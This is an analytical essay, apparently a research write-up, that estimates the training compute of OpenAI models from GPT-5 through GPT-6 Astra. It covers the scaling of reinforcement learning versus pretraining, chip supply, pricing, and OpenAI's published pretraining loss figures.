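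Ord extends the comparison to pretraining. Earlier studies had found that increasing inference compute 1,000 times helps about as much as increasing training compute 100 times. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, RL compute must grow a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, the traditional gap between GPT versions.

He connects this to how little a model learns from a reward. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, whereas in RL it may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP. However, this difference would flatten the slope of the RL curve only if it grew during training. A constant 10,000-fold difference would shift the curve sideways on a logarithmic chart without changing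 its slope. The difference could grow if the model's answers get longer while each still earns a single reward.

By Ord's numbers, matching a threefold increase in pretraining takes 3³ = 27 times as much RL, which contradicts the claim that tripling post-training is as good as tripling pretraining. But this does not overturn the case for post-training in 2025. In the illustration above, raising $2 million of post-training 27-fold adds $52 million, while tripling $200 million of pretraining adds $400 million, nearly eight times as much. Ord himself calls RL a good deal up to that time.

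His numbers matter more for when the bargain ends. Suppose performance grows with the logarithm of pretraining spending P, plus k times the logarithm of post-training spending R. An extra dollar then helps equally in either place when:

R = k × P

If tripling post-training compute is as useful as tripling pretraining compute, k is 1, and a developer should expand post-training until it uses as much compute as pretraining. With Ord's figures, k is 1/3, and the developer should stop at a third of pretraining compute. In the growth table above, post-training passes that point after about six months. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5's RL, from 10% to 200% of pretraining compute, extends well to either side of it. OpenAI may therefore have had few gains left after GPT-5 from RL that needed little compute. Ord first expected one more tenfold increase in RL to be worthwhile. In a version from the following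 month, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times as much RL.

Epoch AI replied directly to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Epoch accepts that models get much of the benefit of RL by writing longer answers, but doubts the 10,000 figure because Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. His November version includes a labelled copy of the o1 charts, which confirms that both cover a hundredfold range of compute, but the charts still have few points.

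A more serious difficulty is that better methods can change the slope, which makes the 10,000-fold figure a poor guide to a permanent limit. Epoch AI points to experiments in which a newer RL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used older method. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold steps, so the required increase falls from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. Those experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3, however, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how far its methods have improved.

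RL also lets models do some tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of thinking, which an exchange rate between RL and inference leaves out. Longer answers cost more, but Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls about 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost.

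### Measurements of RL since 2025

Public experiments support part of each side's case. In the largest, which took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in all, Khatri and colleagues found that the gain from RL follows an S-curve:

gain = maximum gain ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the RL compute, C_mid is the amount that gives half the maximum gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 1, ten times C_mid gives 91% of the maximum gain, and a hundred times gives 99%. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half.

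The recipe affected both the steepness and the ceiling. For example, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% of the problems. This supports the reply to Ord, since a developer can get better returns by improving the method. But there was always a ceiling for a given model and dataset, and adding RL compute close to it achieved almost nothing. A larger model had a higher ceiling. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and also found that larger models learn more from each unit of RL compute, though the advantage does not grow evenly with size.

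RL and pretraining are partly complements, so a developer that neglects one gets less from the other. Two studies looked for the best way to split a fixed compute budget between them. Shen and colleagues trained small models on chess games and then on chess puzzles. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew, and models with more pretraining also improved faster during RL. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) found that the best RL share first rises and then falls, with pretraining taking the largest share. Neither result settles the best split for GPT-5, because the largest pretraining runs in the chess study used 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, around a millionth of GPT-5's estimated total, and the other result comes from a mathematical model.

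Training a model in one subject also may not improve it in others. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. A developer that wants a generally useful model therefore needs training tasks from many fields, which makes OpenAI's reported lack of post-training data a more believable obstacle.

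The clearest public evidence from a commercial model is Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). Its charts show the success rate on training tasks rising linearly with the logarithm of RL steps, and steady improvement on unseen tasks. Meta reports steps rather than FLOP and doesn't compare RL with pretraining, so the charts can't show whether tripling RL helps as much as tripling pretraining.

### Where OpenAI's compute went

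OpenAI was spending more on compute while it trained GPT-5 with less. Epoch AI pieced together the 2024 budget from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors:

| Use of compute in 2024 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other R&D, including experiments and unreleased models | about $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

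The $5 billion R&D total is partly a guess. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was one year's portion of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion. If the cost was spread over four years, the R&D total would be $7 billion, and the final training runs would make up about 7% of it instead of 9.6%. The documents date from September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. The inference figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

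GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of the spending on final training runs. Using the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's cluster size and training time, the run took about 185 million H100-hours, which would cost $370 million at $2 an hour. Even so, OpenAI spent more than ten times as much on R&D compute that year as on this run, its largest.

Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, an increase of $4 billion, which would pay for nearly eleven training runs like GPT-4.5's. The actual figure is not public. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion. That total covers all of OpenAI's costs, so it can't be used to check the projection for R&D compute.

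These sums weaken the reading of Epoch AI's argument in which OpenAI used less compute to save money. In the illustration, reasoning methods save $180 million, which is 2% of a $9 billion budget. A company competing with Anthropic and Google would be unlikely to accept a worse flagship model to save 2%. OpenAI was short of time, researchers' attention, and chips it could divert from other work. A large final run also requires large preparatory runs, as GPT-4.5 did, and each of those delays something else. The tenfold saving mattered because it let OpenAI release a better model in August 2025 instead of a year later.

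### The limit on chips

Josh You gave another reason in his interview with Transformer. Training GPT-5 with about 10²⁷ FLOP, in line with the scaling of earlier versions, would have occupied about half of OpenAI's estimated 500,000 chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible".

His numbers are sound. If all the chips were H100s, 250,000 of them at 40% utilization would perform 10²⁰ FLOP per second and reach 10²⁷ in 116 days using 16-bit arithmetic. Using 8-bit arithmetic could cut that time by about half. Transformer cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute went to inference. That would leave 280,000 chips for all research and training, and the run would use 250,000 of them. If inference took only 26%, its share of the 2024 budget, 370,000 chips would remain and the run would use two-thirds of them. OpenAI would also have had to spread the work over several sites,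 which had caused difficulties on GPT-4.5, because almost no data centre was large enough alone.

This explains why GPT-5 didn't use a hundred times GPT-4's training compute, but not why it used less than GPT-4.5. The middle estimate for GPT-4.5's cluster is about 63,000 H100s, an eighth of the chips that OpenAI had by early 2025, so OpenAI could have done another run of the same size. The better explanation for the drop is that reasoning training produced gains with little compute, and OpenAI didn't have time to apply it to a larger model.

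OpenAI may also have chosen a smaller model because it would cost less to serve. Epoch AI mentions this reason but is unsure how much it mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a smaller, faster and cheaper one. Long reasoning also reduces the savings. GPT-4.5's output price was 15 times GPT-5's, so an answer from GPT-5 costs more if it takes over 15 times as many tokens, an increase within the range seen when Claude used extended thinking. tmychow expects that larger models will eventually be cheaper for hard questions because they need fewer tokens to reach the answer.

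### Whether OpenAI had a choice

Kourabi and Patel describe the same period less favourably. They write that OpenAI used GPT-4o's base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that it had fixed its "pretraining problems" by January 2026. If they are right, OpenAI did no new full pretraining run for GPT-5, and it relied on post-training at least partly because its attempts at a better base model had not worked.

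They don't say what the problems were or how they know. GPT-4.5 is some evidence against a general failure of pretraining. OpenAI finished that run, and according to tmychow's comparison, the model scored about as well as its compute should have allowed. But OpenAI may have failed at something else, such as training a new base model of moderate size, cheap enough to serve to everyone.

The two explanations can both be true, because an unsuccessful pretraining run would have used up months and worsened the shortage of time. They differ on whether OpenAI would have used a larger base model for GPT-5 if one had been ready. OpenAI's spending can't show which is right, because any abandoned run would be included in the billions spent on R&D other than final training runs.

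## The return to larger runs, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, 2026

OpenAI very probably used more compute to train GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, than it had used for GPT-4.5. The company said the run was its largest so far and used more than 100,000 GPUs, but it has not said how long the run took. One month on that many GPUs would give about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and four months would give about 10²⁷. GPT-5.5, released in April, was an earlier step toward larger runs, but outsiders know too little about it to tell whether it used more compute than GPT-4.5.

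### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI predicted the return to larger runs in September 2025, in the same article that explained GPT-5's drop in training compute. Its best guess was that OpenAI's next flagship, which it called "GPT-6", would need much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. One reason was that once post-training made up a large part of the total compute, scaling it further would raise the total substantially.

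The other reason was the supply of chips. Altman had said OpenAI would have "well over 1 million GPUs" online by the end of 2025, though Epoch AI suspected that this count included older chips such as the A100. Large new sites were also opening in phases, including one in Abilene, Texas, for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. Training runs had grown more slowly than the stock of chips, so OpenAI could scale them up quickly when it had a reason to.

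Epoch AI had doubts about its forecast. Good text for pretraining or good tasks for RL might be scarcer than it thought, and it was unsure how to count the compute used by models that write training data for other models. It also expected that a return to the old growth trend might not last long.

The forecast is harder to test because it depends on which model OpenAI names GPT-6. Thompson's *GPT 6* (2026), a page that tracks news of OpenAI's models, lists six versions that OpenAI released between GPT-5 and GPT-6, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6. It also quotes a report in The Information from August 1, 2026, that OpenAI had not yet decided whether to call Astra GPT-6 or something like GPT-5.7. If OpenAI had chosen a name like GPT-5.7, the forecast would have remained formally untested, even with the same training run.

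### Spud, the base model behind GPT-5.5

The first sign of a return to larger pretraining runs was a base model codenamed Spud. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, from April 2026, Brockman told Kantrowitz that Spud was a new pretraining run with "maybe two years worth of research" behind it. He also said that he had spent most of the previous 18 months on the chips and software for such runs. That period began in about October 2024, ten months before GPT-5 came out, so OpenAI was preparing for larger pretraining runs while it was building GPT-5 on a smaller one.

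Kantrowitz asked Brockman whether big runs still mattered now that models learn so much from practice. He answered that the stages of training multiply each other's effects. A model with better pretraining starts RL with more ability and makes fewer mistakes while it practises. He added that OpenAI had come to weigh this benefit against the cost of running the model, which matters for RL as well as for serving users.

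OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) identified it the same day as Spud, which people had for some weeks taken for GPT-6. About six weeks before the release, in March, Altman told an infrastructure conference that OpenAI was training a model at Abilene that he thought would be the best in the world. Thompson's page still labels this remark as probably about GPT-6.

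It is not public where or when OpenAI pretrained Spud. In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company wrote that GPT-5.5 "was trained" at Abilene, which runs Nvidia's GB200 systems. But SemiAnalysis had already reported that only the post-training took place on the cluster of 100,000 GB200 chips, and that the training never reached that scale. Nvidia was more specific in a blog post about a Runway video model, where it listed pretraining and post-training separately among the stages done on its hardware.

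According to Thompson's timeline, Spud finished training in March 2026. The first GB200 racks reached Abilene only in June 2025, so OpenAI may well have pretrained the model on older chips at another site.

Sources also disagree on how new GPT-5.5's base model was. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* makes the stronger claim in its title. SemiAnalysis claims only that Spud was OpenAI's first scale-up of pretraining since GPT-4.5, and says in passing that "Garlic", another OpenAI codename, doesn't count. The narrower claim fits better with Brockman's comments to Kantrowitz, which credited "better base models" for much of the jump in coding ability in December 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5.2. OpenAI could have trained a new base model in 2025 without making the run any larger.

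No one has published a compute figure for GPT-5.5, but the post-training allows a rough calculation. A GB200 system's GPUs each have a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, two and a half times that of an H100. Suppose 100,000 of them did RL for the six weeks between Altman's remark and the release, at 10% utilization:

100,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.1 × (3.6 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

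That is nearly twice Epoch AI's median estimate for all of GPT-5's training, and a third of the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. It is too high if SemiAnalysis is right that the run never used the whole cluster, but it could be too low if the RL began well before Altman spoke. Spud's pretraining would have had to add about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the total to match GPT-4.5's. SemiAnalysis calls the pretraining run a scale-up, and it could have been that large, but a run half that size would also have exceeded anything OpenAI had pretrained since GPT-4.5.

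### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

OpenAI gave one number for Astra's training, a count of more than 100,000 GPUs. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on launch day that the company had used them at its Stargate site in Texas for its largest training run ever. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". When the interviewer asked whether Astra was a new pretraining run and how large the model was, Brockman declined to discuss its internals.

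OpenAI's written documents add little information about training compute. The training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes in general terms how the company filters data and uses RL, but gives no chip count or FLOP figure.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips (the family that includes the GB200), with 400,000 more GPUs "coming online next". He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company, Crusoe, built the Abilene campus and who had said Astra was trained there. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Huang's wording could also mean 100,000 racks of 72 GPUs each, or 7.2 million GPUs. No one has described a training cluster close to that size. OpenAI gave its own figure in GPUs, which works out to about 1,400 racks.

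The dispute over GPT-5.5 is a reason to question the word "run" too, since OpenAI could have used the 100,000 GPUs for RL on top of Spud. But there are good signs that Astra had new pretraining. In the system card, OpenAI attributes part of Astra's improved behaviour to changes in "the composition of our pre-training data", which required at least some new pretraining. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists large investments in pretraining among the sources of the model's abilities, and the loss figures OpenAI published in November show its base models improving markedly during 2026. This evidence doesn't prove that pretraining used all the GPUs, though that is the most natural reading of "largest-ever training run".

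### What the GPU count implies for GPT-4.5

If Astra's training run was OpenAI's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, then GPT-4.5's used no more than about 100,000. This is an inference, since Brockman did not mention GPT-4.5. Satellite images had left open the possibility of a larger number. Epoch AI estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, with a one in ten chance of more, and chips at other sites could have raised the total further. Brockman's statement rules out a total above about 100,000, unless he was counting only the chips at a single site.

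Cutting off the top tenth of Epoch AI's range lowers its middle from about 63,000 chips to about 60,000, which reduces the compute estimate for GPT-4.5 by only about 4%. Nesov's figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP assumes 100,000 H100s, which is now the upper limit for the number of chips, though a run longer than the three months he assumed could have used more compute.

### Estimating Astra's compute

Outside groups do not appear to have published a FLOP estimate for Astra or for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The chip count gives a rate, however. At 40% utilization, 100,000 of these GPUs perform 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or 8.6 × 10²⁴ per day. A run as long as GPT-4's reported 90 days would give:

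100,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The run length is undisclosed, and the result depends directly on it:

| Days of pretraining | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4.5 (2.7 × 10²⁶) | Multiple of GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 | 12 |
| 35 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 | 14 |
| 60 | 5.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 | 25 |
| 90 | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.9 | 37 |
| 120 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 | 49 |

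A 35-day run would only have matched Nesov's estimate of GPT-4.5's compute. Training with ten times as much compute would have taken more than ten months. If OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed, every FLOP figure in the table doubles. Utilization could also have been lower than 40%, as it probably was early in GPT-4.5's run.

The training dates narrow the range a little. Thompson guesses that Astra's training began around January 2026 and that pretraining ended around July, about 180 days later. But OpenAI was using Abilene for GPT-5.5 in March. If Astra's main run had to wait for GPT-5.5 to finish, it started in late April at the earliest. By August 1, OpenAI was crediting an internal version of Astra with new mathematical results, so the model had already been through pretraining and a good deal of RL. A late-April start would leave about 100 days for both. RL continued into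 August, with a pause that Thompson dates to August 14–28.

Sixty days of pretraining followed by 50 days of RL at 10% utilization would fit this schedule:

5.2 × 10²⁶ + 1.1 × 10²⁶ ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This estimate is 2.3 times the middle estimate for GPT-4.5 and about 30 times GPT-4's compute. It is a guess based on dates, and its weakest assumption is that GPT-5.5 and Astra could not have trained at the Abilene site at the same time. The site was still growing, and OpenAI could have started training Astra on newly installed racks while GPT-5.5 was training on others.

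Astra's pretraining alone probably used more compute than all of GPT-4.5's training. The bell-curve method used for the earlier models gives this about a 90% chance, assuming an 80% range of 40 to 120 days for Astra's pretraining and the same range as before for GPT-4.5. For Astra to have used less, its pretraining would have had to be short, or GPT-4.5's run would have had to be near the top of its range. RL makes it more likely that Astra used more compute in total, as does OpenAI's description of the run as its largest ever, if the company was measuring compute and not just the number of chips.

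The result would be less clear if all 100,000 GPUs had done only RL. At 10% utilization, 90 days of RL comes to 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than GPT-4.5's middle estimate. The comparison would then depend on the base model's compute, which is unknown for Spud. Still, Epoch AI's forecast very probably came true a little less than a year later, under the name it had used.

### Astra's price

Developers pay $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra, according to OpenAI. OpenAI's prices had been rising since GPT-5:

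| Model | Released | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $75 | $150 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $1.25 | $10 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | $2.50 | $15 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $5 | $30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $50 |

The input price doubled at each of the last three steps in the table. Chips improved over the same period, so prices most likely rose because the models became larger. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much as GPT-5.4 but produced tokens about as fast, as one would expect from a larger model on faster hardware.

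Astra is still much cheaper than GPT-4.5 was, at less than a seventh of the input price and a third of the output price, but that doesn't show it is a smaller model. OpenAI now has the 72-chip racks, which run very large models far more efficiently than the eight-chip servers it mostly had when GPT-4.5 came out. Monitoring also pushes Astra's price up, because OpenAI runs software to check the model's behaviour whenever the model uses tools, and says this takes significant compute. The price therefore fits a model well above GPT-5's size, but doesn't show whether Astra is larger or smaller than GPT-4.5.

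### Whether Epoch AI's reasons held

The supply of chips had changed as Epoch AI expected. In 16-bit arithmetic, 100,000 of the new GPUs do the work of 250,000 H100s. Josh You had called it irresponsible to use that much capacity for a single training run in early 2025, when it was half of OpenAI's total. If OpenAI reached a million GPUs by the end of that year and they averaged the speed of an H100, that capacity was a quarter of the total.

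With the new chips, OpenAI also avoided some of the trouble it had with GPT-4.5. That run needed several clusters, and in the April 2025 conversation that Lockwood transcribes, Tootoonchian said the next tenfold increase would require better fault tolerance, the ability to keep training when parts fail. For Astra, OpenAI had enough chips at one site. But when Stratechery's interviewer suggested that a difficult start with Nvidia's new hardware had delayed very large models, Brockman agreed. That delay, along with the reasons Epoch AI gave for GPT-5, may help explain why more than a year and a half passed between GPT-4.5 and a run that clearly exceeded it.

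Epoch AI's worry about training data did not prove decisive at this scale. For 60 days of pretraining on 100,000 GPUs, Nesov's formula for the best balance of model size and data gives about 850 billion active parameters and 100 trillion tokens. That is eight times as many tokens as GPT-4 reportedly trained on, but OpenAI could reach it by training on 20 trillion unique tokens five times. A model with 250 billion active parameters would need 350 trillion tokens to use the same compute, so the data supply is another reason to think that Astra is considerably larger than GPT-5.

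Deciding what to count as training compute has become harder. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its first model trained with other models playing a significant role in supervision. The usual definition excludes the compute those models used, and OpenAI has not disclosed the amount.

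## What OpenAI's published loss figures show, November and December 2026

GPT-5's base model was very probably worse at predicting text than GPT-4.5's, judging by loss figures OpenAI published on November 22, 2026. This supports the estimate that GPT-5's pretraining took less compute, because OpenAI is unlikely to have ended up with a worse predictor if it used more compute and methods at least as good. But outsiders can't convert the figures into FLOP, and the figures don't cover anything OpenAI does to a model after pretraining.

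### How pretraining loss works

A base model gives every possible next token a probability. As Raschka explains, its loss on a text is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. OpenAI calls this average "log-perplexity". A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero on real text because some of what people write is unpredictable.

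Here are two invented models reading the same four tokens of a computer program:

| Token that came next | Model A's probability | Negative log | Model B's probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Second | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Fourth | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Average (the loss) | | 0.90 | | 0.76 |

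The two averages are close to the real figures for GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap between them adds up with each token, so over 100 tokens, Model B would assign the actual text about two million times the probability that Model A does.

The test text has to be new to the model, since otherwise a low loss might only reflect memorization. OpenAI uses a fixed sample of its own internal source code. In the April 2025 conversation about GPT-4.5, its staff had already called the internal codebase their best held-out test because they knew it was "not out there", according to Lockwood's transcript.

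### The figures for OpenAI's models

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures to support a proposal that developers use loss to set common limits on AI development. He acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. The chart covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists rounded values for the two oldest models, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, has more exact ones for several others:

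| Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

The last loss value for a released model is for GPT-6.2 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra may have had the same base model. Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and by August 1 OpenAI had credited an internal version of Astra with new mathematical results.

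The best evidence for GPT-5 is a reading of the whole chart in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Apart from GPT-4.5, it describes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. GPT-5 came out four months before GPT-5.2, so its base model's loss was presumably also around 0.90, clearly worse than GPT-4.5's 0.876. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT 5 and 2025 so far*, a LessWrong post, had guessed in 2025 that GPT-5's base model was not substantially better than earlier ones.

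The close match between GPT-4o, o1 and o3 also fits SemiAnalysis's report that OpenAI built both reasoning models on GPT-4o's base model. OpenAI more likely reused one model, perhaps with some newer text added for o3, than reached the same loss by chance in separate pretraining runs.

OpenAI's pretraining could have improved even while the loss stayed flat. If tmychow is right that models of GPT-4o's generation were a quarter to an eighth of GPT-4's size, GPT-4o matched GPT-4's predictions with far less computation per token, and OpenAI had used its better methods to make the model cheaper to run. Brockman may have meant this kind of improvement when he credited "better base models" for the coding gains of December 2025, when the loss had hardly moved.

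GPT-4o's improvement over GPT-4 may also be larger than the chart shows. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the same model would have a higher loss on them. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If it doesn't, GPT-4o improved on GPT-4 by more than 0.006. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 is probably more reliable, as long as both used the newer tokenizer.

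### What the figures add to the compute estimates

The estimate that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 had depended on the assumption that OpenAI pretrained GPT-5 at about GPT-4o's scale. The loss figures are a new kind of evidence for that assumption. GPT-5's loss should have been 0.876 or lower if OpenAI had pretrained it with as much compute as GPT-4.5.

The loss figures also count against Nesov's scenario, in which OpenAI trained a GPT-5 with about 260 billion active parameters on 310 trillion tokens. Training on more text lowers a model's loss even when its size stays the same. By the usual scaling formulas, that run would have reached about the same loss as GPT-4.5, or a slightly lower one. A smaller version of the run, with 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, should also have ended well below GPT-4's loss.

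Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 could be too high. If GPT-4o's base model only matched GPT-4's loss, it needed the same effective compute as GPT-4. With efficiency improving three- to fourfold a year over the 14 months between the two releases, that would have taken only 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below Epoch AI's minimum of 10²⁵ for GPT-4o. The real figure was probably higher than this calculation suggests, because training a small model on a great deal of text uses more compute than the best balance of model size and text would, and because the tokenizer change may hide some improvement. Still, the loss figures give no reason to raise the GPT-5 estimate.

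The chart weakens the case that GPT-5.5 had a very large pretraining run. Its base model had about the same loss as GPT-4.5's, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. OpenAI had about two more years to work on its methods, so it could have reached that loss with considerably less compute than it used for GPT-4.5.

### Why the losses don't convert into FLOP

A developer can lower the loss by using more compute or by using it more efficiently, and the chart shows only the combined result. Converting loss into compute would require a curve of loss against compute for one fixed set of methods, and OpenAI has published none for this test.

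GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 come closest to providing one, because OpenAI trained them at nearly the same time. The gap between their losses is 0.028. By the hardware estimate, GPT-4.5 used between 5 and 27 times GPT-4o's compute, depending on where GPT-4o lies in Epoch AI's range. If compute alone caused the gap, then:

- At 5.4 times the compute, each tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.028 ÷ log₁₀(5.4) ≈ 0.038.
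- At 27 times the compute, each tenfold increase lowers it by 0.028 ÷ log₁₀(27) ≈ 0.020.

GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is another 0.115 below GPT-4.5's. Reaching it by compute alone would take about 1,000 times GPT-4.5's compute with the first slope, and more than 500,000 times with the second. These estimates are so far apart that the method is useless for measuring effective compute, and it rests on just two models, one of which had a troubled training run.

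It does support one conclusion, that larger training runs can't explain most of the improvement since GPT-4.5. Astra's pretraining probably used two to four times GPT-4.5's total compute, and even a fourfold increase wouldn't lower the loss by 0.115 at any reasonable slope. At three times the steeper of the two slopes, a drop that large would still take ten times GPT-4.5's compute. Most of the improvement must have come from better methods and data.

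Differences in loss of a few thousandths probably mean nothing. According to 机器之心, Kaplan pointed out in his reply to Pachocki that developers can change the loss without affecting how good the model is after RL. For instance, they can lower the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, differently near the end of pretraining. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small.

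### What post-training added to GPT-4o's base

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but very different abilities. Anthropic scores models on the AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

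OpenAI's o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the models compared here and scored 137. OpenAI had therefore gained 10 points over GPT-4o by pretraining a much larger model, and 15.5 points by adding reasoning training that probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. In early 2025, these results would have given a company good reason to focus on RL on a smaller base model, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5.

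Part of the gain probably came from longer thinking rather than from training, as Epoch AI had found with Claude. OpenAI's models may also have been at a small disadvantage, because Anthropic tested them in their public configurations and its own models in their best internal ones. This doesn't affect comparisons among OpenAI's models.

Anthropic found the same pattern at home. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of about 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then to about 140. (Claude's losses are not comparable with OpenAI's, because each company tests on its own code, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains.)

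Progress on the ECI across the industry sped up by about 90% in April 2024, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links to the rise of reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, argues that this speed-up came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's had a similar one only in late 2025. If so, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast while their pretraining loss was almost flat.

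### The sudden fall in 2026

In 2026 the loss began to fall faster. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. The first line falls by about 0.022 a year. The second starts in February 2026 and falls by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. METR put the range for the acceleration at roughly 4 to 10 times, according to 机器之心.

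The factor of seven depends a good deal on the starting point. The first line falls by about 0.07 in total over the three years and a few months before the break, while the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. The early slope therefore averages one large improvement at the start with very little afterwards. The break would look much sharper if the first line started at GPT-4. A single line from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra shows the loss falling by about 0.04 a year.

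METR noted that OpenAI's models show no acceleration of similar size in capabilities, as measured by the ECI. In a December 5 research note, summarized in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested that this might be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss depends on how well a model predicts each token without reasoning first, whereas on most benchmarks a model can write thousands of tokens before it answers. An older model with a weaker base could partly compensate by reasoning longer, and a newer one might gain less from doing so. The loss would then fall suddenly while benchmark scores continued on their earlier path. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its usual reports.

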